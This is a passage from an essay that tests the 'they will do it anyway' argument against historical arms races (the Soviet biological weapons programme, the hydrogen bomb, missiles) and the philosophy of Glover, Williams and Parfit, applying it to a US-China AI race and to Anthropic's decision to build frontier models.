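On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. The resulting convention opened for signature in April 1972.

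The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a large new programme to some time between 1969 and 1971. Its purpose was to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective weapons. A supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, did much of the work. The programme became the largest of its kind in history and continued until President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it and ordered it to stop in 1992.

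The United States did hold back in this case, but Zilinskas describes causes of the new Soviet programme other than American restraint. In the late 1960s the old programme was achieving so little that, according to a scientist who later worked in the new one, the military considered ending it. The ambition of a biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, helped revive it. He saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West after decades in which the government forced biologists to accept the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He wanted money for modern biotechnology and reportedly said that the party leadership would pay for a weapon but not for ten new drugs. The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the programme.

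He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who was in charge of biological weapons. Zilinskas also describes a military command that believed the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States and that had fought border clashes with China in 1969.

Soviet officials had their own inevitability premise. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. By then this was false, and the Americans had tried to show it by destroying their weapons in front of reporters and, in August 1972, letting the Soviet health minister visit former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets said the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies, a claim that no visit to a military laboratory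 could disprove.

American intelligence may have strengthened this suspicion when it used a double agent to pass the Soviet Union false reports that the United States was secretly continuing the work. The Soviet leadership intensified its programme in January 1973, at about the time the reports arrived. The reports can't be the original cause, because the decision to build the new programme came earlier. Zilinskas also thinks that senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known the American programme had ended, even if they didn't tell the people who relied on them for information. If so, the belief was useful to the programme's supporters but not entirely sincere.

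All the Soviet documents from the time remain classified, so we know less about this decision than about the others. Most of the evidence comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who weren't senior enough to know how the leadership reached its decisions. Zilinskas and Leitenberg wrote the standard history together, so their accounts aren't independent. The programme certainly existed and grew, but the reasons given for this are partly inferred.

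Some Americans warned that the Soviet Union would continue its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, and they were right. But the United States lost little, because its officials had decided that biological weapons weren't much use to the military, and it kept its nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme gave Moscow no new power over anyone. It did endanger Soviet citizens, more than 60 of whom died in 1979 after anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk.

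If the United States had kept its programme, the Soviet one would probably have grown anyway, and Soviet supporters of the programme could have cited a real American threat. There might also have been no treaty. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it, but because of it Moscow had to hide the programme, and a later government could admit that the programme had been illegal.

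### Right twice and wrong twice

The claim that "they will do it anyway" was largely right about the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, but wrong about Germany and, for several crucial years, about Soviet missiles. Both mistakes were about what the rival had managed to do. Americans were right to fear Hitler's and Khrushchev's intentions, but a hostile government may lack the means to build a weapon or decide that it isn't worth the effort.

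The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists had stopped fearing a German bomb, and the American missile force kept growing after satellite images had disproved the supposed Soviet lead. By then each programme had money, staff and new justifications. A government that joins a race because of the inevitability premise may therefore find it hard to stop if the premise turns out to be false. Advocates of seeking the lead in AI should be able to say in advance what evidence about China would change the policy, and who would have the authority to change it.

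The cases in which the rival went ahead and built the weapon are more useful for judging what happens afterward. The Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs, overtook the United States in ICBMs and secretly assembled an enormous biological arsenal, but none of this allowed it to dominate, even though it had almost no competitors in biological weapons for twenty years. The history sometimes supports the prediction that a rival will build the weapon, but not that it will then dominate.

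Holding back was not always a safe choice for the United States. In the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons cases, atomic bombs protected the country, and it had them because it had raced to build them earlier. If Germany had been close to a bomb in 1942, restraint could have been a disaster.

### How much four cases can prove

Only one of the cases is a direct observation of r0, again in the sense of the chance that the rival builds the weapon.

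| Case | What the United States did | Did the rival press on? | What the case is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Raced in secret | No | What Germany did without knowing of the American project |
| Hydrogen bomb | Raced after a public announcement | Yes | r1, with Sakharov's testimony about r0 |
| Missiles | Raced | Slowly, then on a large scale | r1 |
| Biological weapons | Held back | Yes | r0 |

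The one case of American restraint went badly, and Sakharov thought that restraint over the hydrogen bomb would have done no better. Critics of the premise who expect a rival to reciprocate restraint should take this seriously. But both examples, like the missile gap, concern a single rival, the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, when it and the United States were preparing to fight each other. The fourth example concerns a country already at war.

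These cases aren't a fair sample either, because historians write much more about races that produced huge arsenals than about weapons that two governments considered and then dropped. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee also discussed producing material for radiological warfare, which spreads radioactive poison without a nuclear explosion. Such weapons never became an important part of either side's arsenal. Adding cases like this one to the list would make the premise look weaker, while adding more countries that secretly broke their promises would make it look stronger.

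Even if we ignored all this and treated the four cases as a random sample, with no prior view of how often such predictions come true, two successes in four would mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. That range is too wide to estimate how China will behave, but the cases do refute both the claim that rivals always press on and the claim that they always reciprocate, since a single counterexample is enough to refute either.

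### Where AI differs

Governments owned or controlled the weapons programmes in all four cases, so Truman could order the hydrogen bomb and Nixon could close the biological laboratories. Today companies build the most advanced AI in both the United States and China, and they compete with domestic as well as foreign rivals. An American president who wanted to hold back would need laws or agreements to bind companies that have their own reasons to continue. Chinese companies have such reasons too, so a Chinese company continuing to develop AI is weaker evidence of a national bid for dominance than a Soviet missile base was.

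AI is also harder to monitor than missiles. Satellites settled the missile gap within about a year, and the committee could rely on detecting a hydrogen bomb because, as its members explained, nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding it. A laboratory can test an AI model without anyone outside noticing. In this, AI is closer to biological weapons, which Soviet scientists developed for two decades in institutes that looked civilian. A government that is holding back may also be unable to prove it, as the Soviet suspicion that American universities were hiding weapons work shows. But as long as the most capable systems need very large data centres, AI is probably easier to monitor than biological weapons.

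The committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use, so giving it up would not have hurt the economy. AI is useful in medicine, industry and office work, and no government will give that up. A limit on AI would have to separate the dangerous uses from the rest. The biological weapons convention tries to do this by banning work that has no peaceful justification, but the Soviet programme showed how easily a government can pass off weapons work as peaceful when nobody inspects it.

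The last difference is in what a country can fall back on. The committee's members could name a weapon that would make up for the one they didn't want to build. Someone who recommends holding back on AI also has to name a substitute. The obvious candidate is still the nuclear arsenal, though it would do less to protect Taiwan.

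## Whether "they will do it anyway" is a good reason

Suppose the Chinese government will seek dominance through AI whatever the United States does. An American official who says "they will do it anyway" could mean three different things. The official may be making a **forecast** about China's conduct, and someone who believes it could favor racing, relying on nuclear deterrence, or spending the money on protecting power stations from cyberattack. The official may be offering an **excuse**, that their own act makes no difference because the harm will happen with or without them. Or the official may be giving a **reason** to act, that somebody is going to do it and it will be better if the official does.

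Tony Blair used the excuse in July 2002, when he was the British prime minister. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* opens with his remark that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". His point depended on British weapons being interchangeable with anyone else's, and he didn't claim there that they were better. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen says that Philip Hammond, a former foreign secretary, has argued along similar lines, and replies that such sales do harm the victims of the regimes that buy the weapons.

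The claim that a democracy must lead is a reason that depends on a large difference between American and Chinese dominance, while "they will do it anyway" is an excuse that depends on there being no difference. An advocate therefore can't use both about the same harm, for example by saying that it matters enormously which country leads and then dismissing a question about the risks because they would arise anyway.

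An advocate could consistently say that humans are equally likely to lose control of AI whether or not the United States builds it, and that American policy can change only who ends up in charge. But the first claim needs evidence. It is false if a second competitor leads the first to cut corners, or if Chinese laboratories get further by learning from American models, as they do now. In either case, American efforts add to the danger, and the advocate has to count that against them.

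"Someone else will" can mean that someone else will do it *instead* or *as well*. If Britain refuses to sell rifles to a regime and another country sells them instead, the regime has as many rifles as it would have had if Britain had sold them. In an AI race, however, both countries are building. American superintelligence replaces Chinese superintelligence only if the United States builds it first and then stops China from finishing. If China is free to finish a year later, the American lead may help to deter it, but the world will then have two such systems, so the choice is no longer the one described by "better us than them".

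### The weapons scientist

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (Glover, 2003, Polish translation), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in a similar way. Glover points out that this argument would excuse almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. Few of us take it seriously in those cases, but he thinks people who judge acts by their consequences will find it very hard to answer.

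He separates acts that make a small difference from acts that make none. Some differences only look small beside a huge problem. Saving one person from a famine still matters even if thousands of others die. Other differences really are tiny, and he illustrates these with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before.

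Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts together do noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. The principle applies well to the pressure AI developers put on one another. A company that releases a model two weeks early may leave its competitors only slightly less time to test theirs, but it can't treat its share of the pressure as zero.

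Other outcomes are all or nothing. A candidate who needs 1,000 votes gains nothing from the 999th if the 1,000th never comes. The race to superintelligence may be like this, and a company or country with little chance of affecting who gets there first may think it can ignore that chance. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) argues that this is a mistake when the stakes are high. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance of a component causing a disaster, and reactors contained many such components, there would soon be a disaster.

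People often object to an act that makes no difference at all by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't think this helps. The scientist's act, fully described, is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the results would be no worse. We can get a different answer by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, but then the advice may be disastrous. Glover's example is a state in a balance of terror that disarms because every state ought to, and is destroyed because it was the only one that did. So the claim that nobody should race doesn't establish that the United States shouldn't if China will.

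Glover finds it more promising to look at side effects. The scientist might do useful research in another job that someone else in that job might not do. Taking the weapons job makes such work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and refusing on principle discredits it a little. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. But side effects don't always decide the question. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody.

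The United States is in Russell's position, because other governments watch what it does. Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it, as when people abandon a currency because others have. If American conduct influences what Britain, India or the Gulf states do about AI, it has larger effects than a comparison with China alone would suggest. The direction of that influence is less certain, since some governments might see American restraint as an opportunity.

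Even when "they will do it anyway" is a sound excuse, it can be dangerous for people to get used to it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to justify terrible behaviour. One remedy would be to keep the idea secret from most people. Politicians who want support for a race can't do that, because they have to make the argument in public, where the rival hears it too.

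Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) objects instead that Glover considers only whether an act makes a difference to others. Someone who cares about fairness thinks it is wrong to take advantage of other people's restraint even if nobody loses by it. This is a good objection to a state that races while its rivals hold back, but it has little force when a rival is racing too, because there is then no restraint to take advantage of.

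### George's job

Two years before Glover, Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses. He also knows that the post would then go to another man, who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster. He is recommending George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

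George therefore has a reason to take the job, and not just an excuse, because the weapons will be developed more slowly if he does. He is in much the same position as a democracy that dislikes the AI race but thinks it would run the technology better than its rival.

A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams disagrees and traces the mistake to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. On that view, George must give up a conviction he takes seriously and work on the weapons himself because of what a stranger would otherwise do. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity because it separates his actions from the convictions they ought to come from.

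But Williams allows that a keener rival may sometimes be a good reason. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but denies that this is obvious. An advocate of seeking the lead could accept Williams's view and argue that AI is like Jim's case, because permanent authoritarian rule would be far worse than nineteen deaths. The comparison is imperfect, because Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a government that enters an AI race doesn't know what its rival would otherwise have done. The government may also have to keep racing for years, while Jim has to shoot only once.

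Williams adds that if Jim refused and the captain said, "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal gives the captain an opportunity but doesn't make him shoot. Governments that say a rival has left them no choice are likewise choosing to race, even if they have a good reason.

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can reply that George is putting his own conscience ahead of the people the weapons may kill. Williams anticipates that George will be called squeamish. He says this charge works only on someone who already regards his moral feelings as unpleasant experiences to be weighed against other things, whereas George takes them as a sign that the work is wrong. That is a fair answer to the charge of squeamishness, but it doesn't address the concern about the people who may be killed.

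Parfit gives the consequentialist a better argument. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another's arm, and I know that someone else will certainly save the life if I don't. I should save the arm, because only that choice leaves anyone better off. Parfit applies the same reasoning to killing. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer. By this standard, George harms nobody by taking a job that a worse man would otherwise take, and the people the weapons threaten would presumably want him to take it.

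For a decision that affects millions of people, this reply is stronger than Williams's objection. A government has no personal integrity to preserve, and it shouldn't leave its citizens in danger to avoid a morally compromising act. Williams's argument applies more directly to the individual researchers whom a government or company asks to do the work. But the consequentialist's answer depends on what would happen if George took the job. He might become absorbed in the research, as many of the scientists at Los Alamos did. Or the laboratory might hire the zealous man as well, and George would only have added one more weapons scientist.

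### Harm that two people do together

In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither of them would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. He says the same of a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together, the torturers leave the victims in agony.

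To work out who belongs to the group that does the harm, Parfit looks for the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If two states race and cause a catastrophe, his test gives different answers depending on why they raced:

- If each would have raced regardless, and either project would have caused the catastrophe alone, they are like the two gunmen, and both did the harm.
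- If China would have raced regardless and the United States raced only in response, China did the harm, because it could have prevented the catastrophe by itself.
- If each raced only because the other did, either could have prevented the catastrophe by visibly holding back. "They would have done it anyway" is then false for both.

If the inevitability premise is true and the United States is reluctant to race, then China is responsible for the race. Chinese officials who believe that Washington would have raced regardless can blame the United States by the same reasoning. The two governments can't both be right, and neither can find out whether it is right by examining only its own motives.

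Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unpublished rough draft, he argues that we don't need to appeal to what a group does in order to judge what one member should do. What you will do is part of my circumstances when I decide how to act, but not when we ask how the two of us should act. Each person may therefore act rightly while the two together act wrongly. So the fact that the United States and China would both be better off if neither raced does not by itself show that the United States is wrong to race.

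Parfit still blames both gunmen. If neither knew about the other, each is to blame for trying to kill a man. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong by making the agreement, because it made the other more likely to shoot. By the time they fired, it may have been true that neither shot made a difference, but their agreement had helped to bring that about. Two governments that announce they will do whatever it takes to win may do something similar. Each might later be right that it could no longer stop the race by dropping out, and still bear some responsibility for that situation. This doesn't apply if the rival was always going to race, because the announcements then changed nothing.

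He also considers when someone should aim for the best joint outcome without knowing whether the other person will. If trying alone does no harm, any chance that the other will join in is reason enough to try, but if it makes things worse, the decision depends on how likely the other is to join. Advocates of seeking the lead believe that holding back alone would make things much worse, so for them the decision whether to hold back depends on how the rival would respond.

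### When both sides say it

When officials in Washington and Beijing each say that the other side will build superintelligence anyway, they give each other more reason to say it. Both forecasts may be accurate, but each would be accurate partly because of the other, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence that a race was inevitable.

A related mistake is to treat one's own choice as already settled. An observer in Brazil can reasonably predict that someone will build superintelligence, based partly on what American companies are doing. An American president deciding whether to restrain those companies can't use the same prediction, because it assumes the decision he has yet to make. He has to ask what would happen without the American effort. Chinese laboratories rely on American chips and copy American methods, so superintelligence would probably at least be delayed, even if those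 laboratories never gave up.

He may treat China's decision as a fact if it doesn't depend on his own. If it does, he can take as given only how China would respond to each of his options, which is why the break-even calculation needed two probabilities. If China will race regardless of what he does, both probabilities are 1 and this objection disappears.

The argument doesn't necessarily contain an error just because two enemies can both use it to justify racing each other, though some critics might think so. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can reason correctly and still end up worse off than if neither had raced. Parfit's distinction between what each does and what they do together allows for this.

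Unlike "they will do it anyway," "better us than them" compares the two sides. If authoritarian dominance would be worse for the world, as assumed here, then only the democracy is right to make this argument. But the Americans' better argument won't make the Chinese government hold back. It will act on its own view of which country should lead, and the United States has to plan for that.

The symmetry also gives some reason for hope. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it were sure the other would hold back, so it doesn't need the other's plans as a reason. Someone who says "we would rather not, but they will do it anyway" is describing a trust dilemma. If both governments say this and mean it, they have good grounds for negotiating. One test is to ask what they would do if the rival verifiably stopped. Amodei's proposals for China go as far as a full pause, so he seems to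 have an answer. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins is a reason to continue even if China stopped, so "they will do it anyway" isn't the real reason for anyone who holds that view.

### A careful company that builds what it fears

Companies use the argument too. Anthropic is building powerful AI while warning about its dangers. One defence of building it is Amodei's warning that not doing so may leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

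The warning may be sound for democracies as a whole, but it is a poor reason for any one company to build frontier AI. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the United States would probably still be ahead of China. Anthropic's place would be taken mostly by its American competitors. To justify its work, the company needs to show that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than with those competitors alone, which doesn't follow even if America would use AI better than China.

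Anthropic has an argument of the right kind, the "race to the top" in careful practices, but it has to answer Mowshowitz's objection that its models also spur others on. Anthropic takes unusual care over safety, but that didn't make its Mythos Preview model any less alarming to the Chinese analyst.

Anthropic differs from a reluctant weapons scientist like George in two ways. George fills the only vacancy and so keeps the zealous man out, whereas Anthropic doesn't keep any other developer out, although it does hire researchers who might otherwise have worked for a less careful company. George can also work slowly, while a company that wants to lead by example can't fall too far behind. Setting an example from second place would ease the pressure to win, but the company would still have to build models nearly as powerful as anyone's.

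Glover thought a scientist who took the weapons job could still campaign against such work, but would look like a hypocrite and achieve less. Amodei's experience suggests that doing the work can instead give a critic more influence. Altman and Musk, who endorsed his call for a slowdown, might have paid less attention to someone who didn't run a leading laboratory. But agreeing is easy, and the three companies went on competing.

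To know whether Anthropic has made AI safer by taking part, we would have to know how fast and how carefully its competitors would have worked without it. They have probably copied some of its precautions but also hurried to match its models. Its defence depends on the copying having improved safety more than the hurrying reduced it, and we can't infer this from the fact that others would have built powerful AI anyway.
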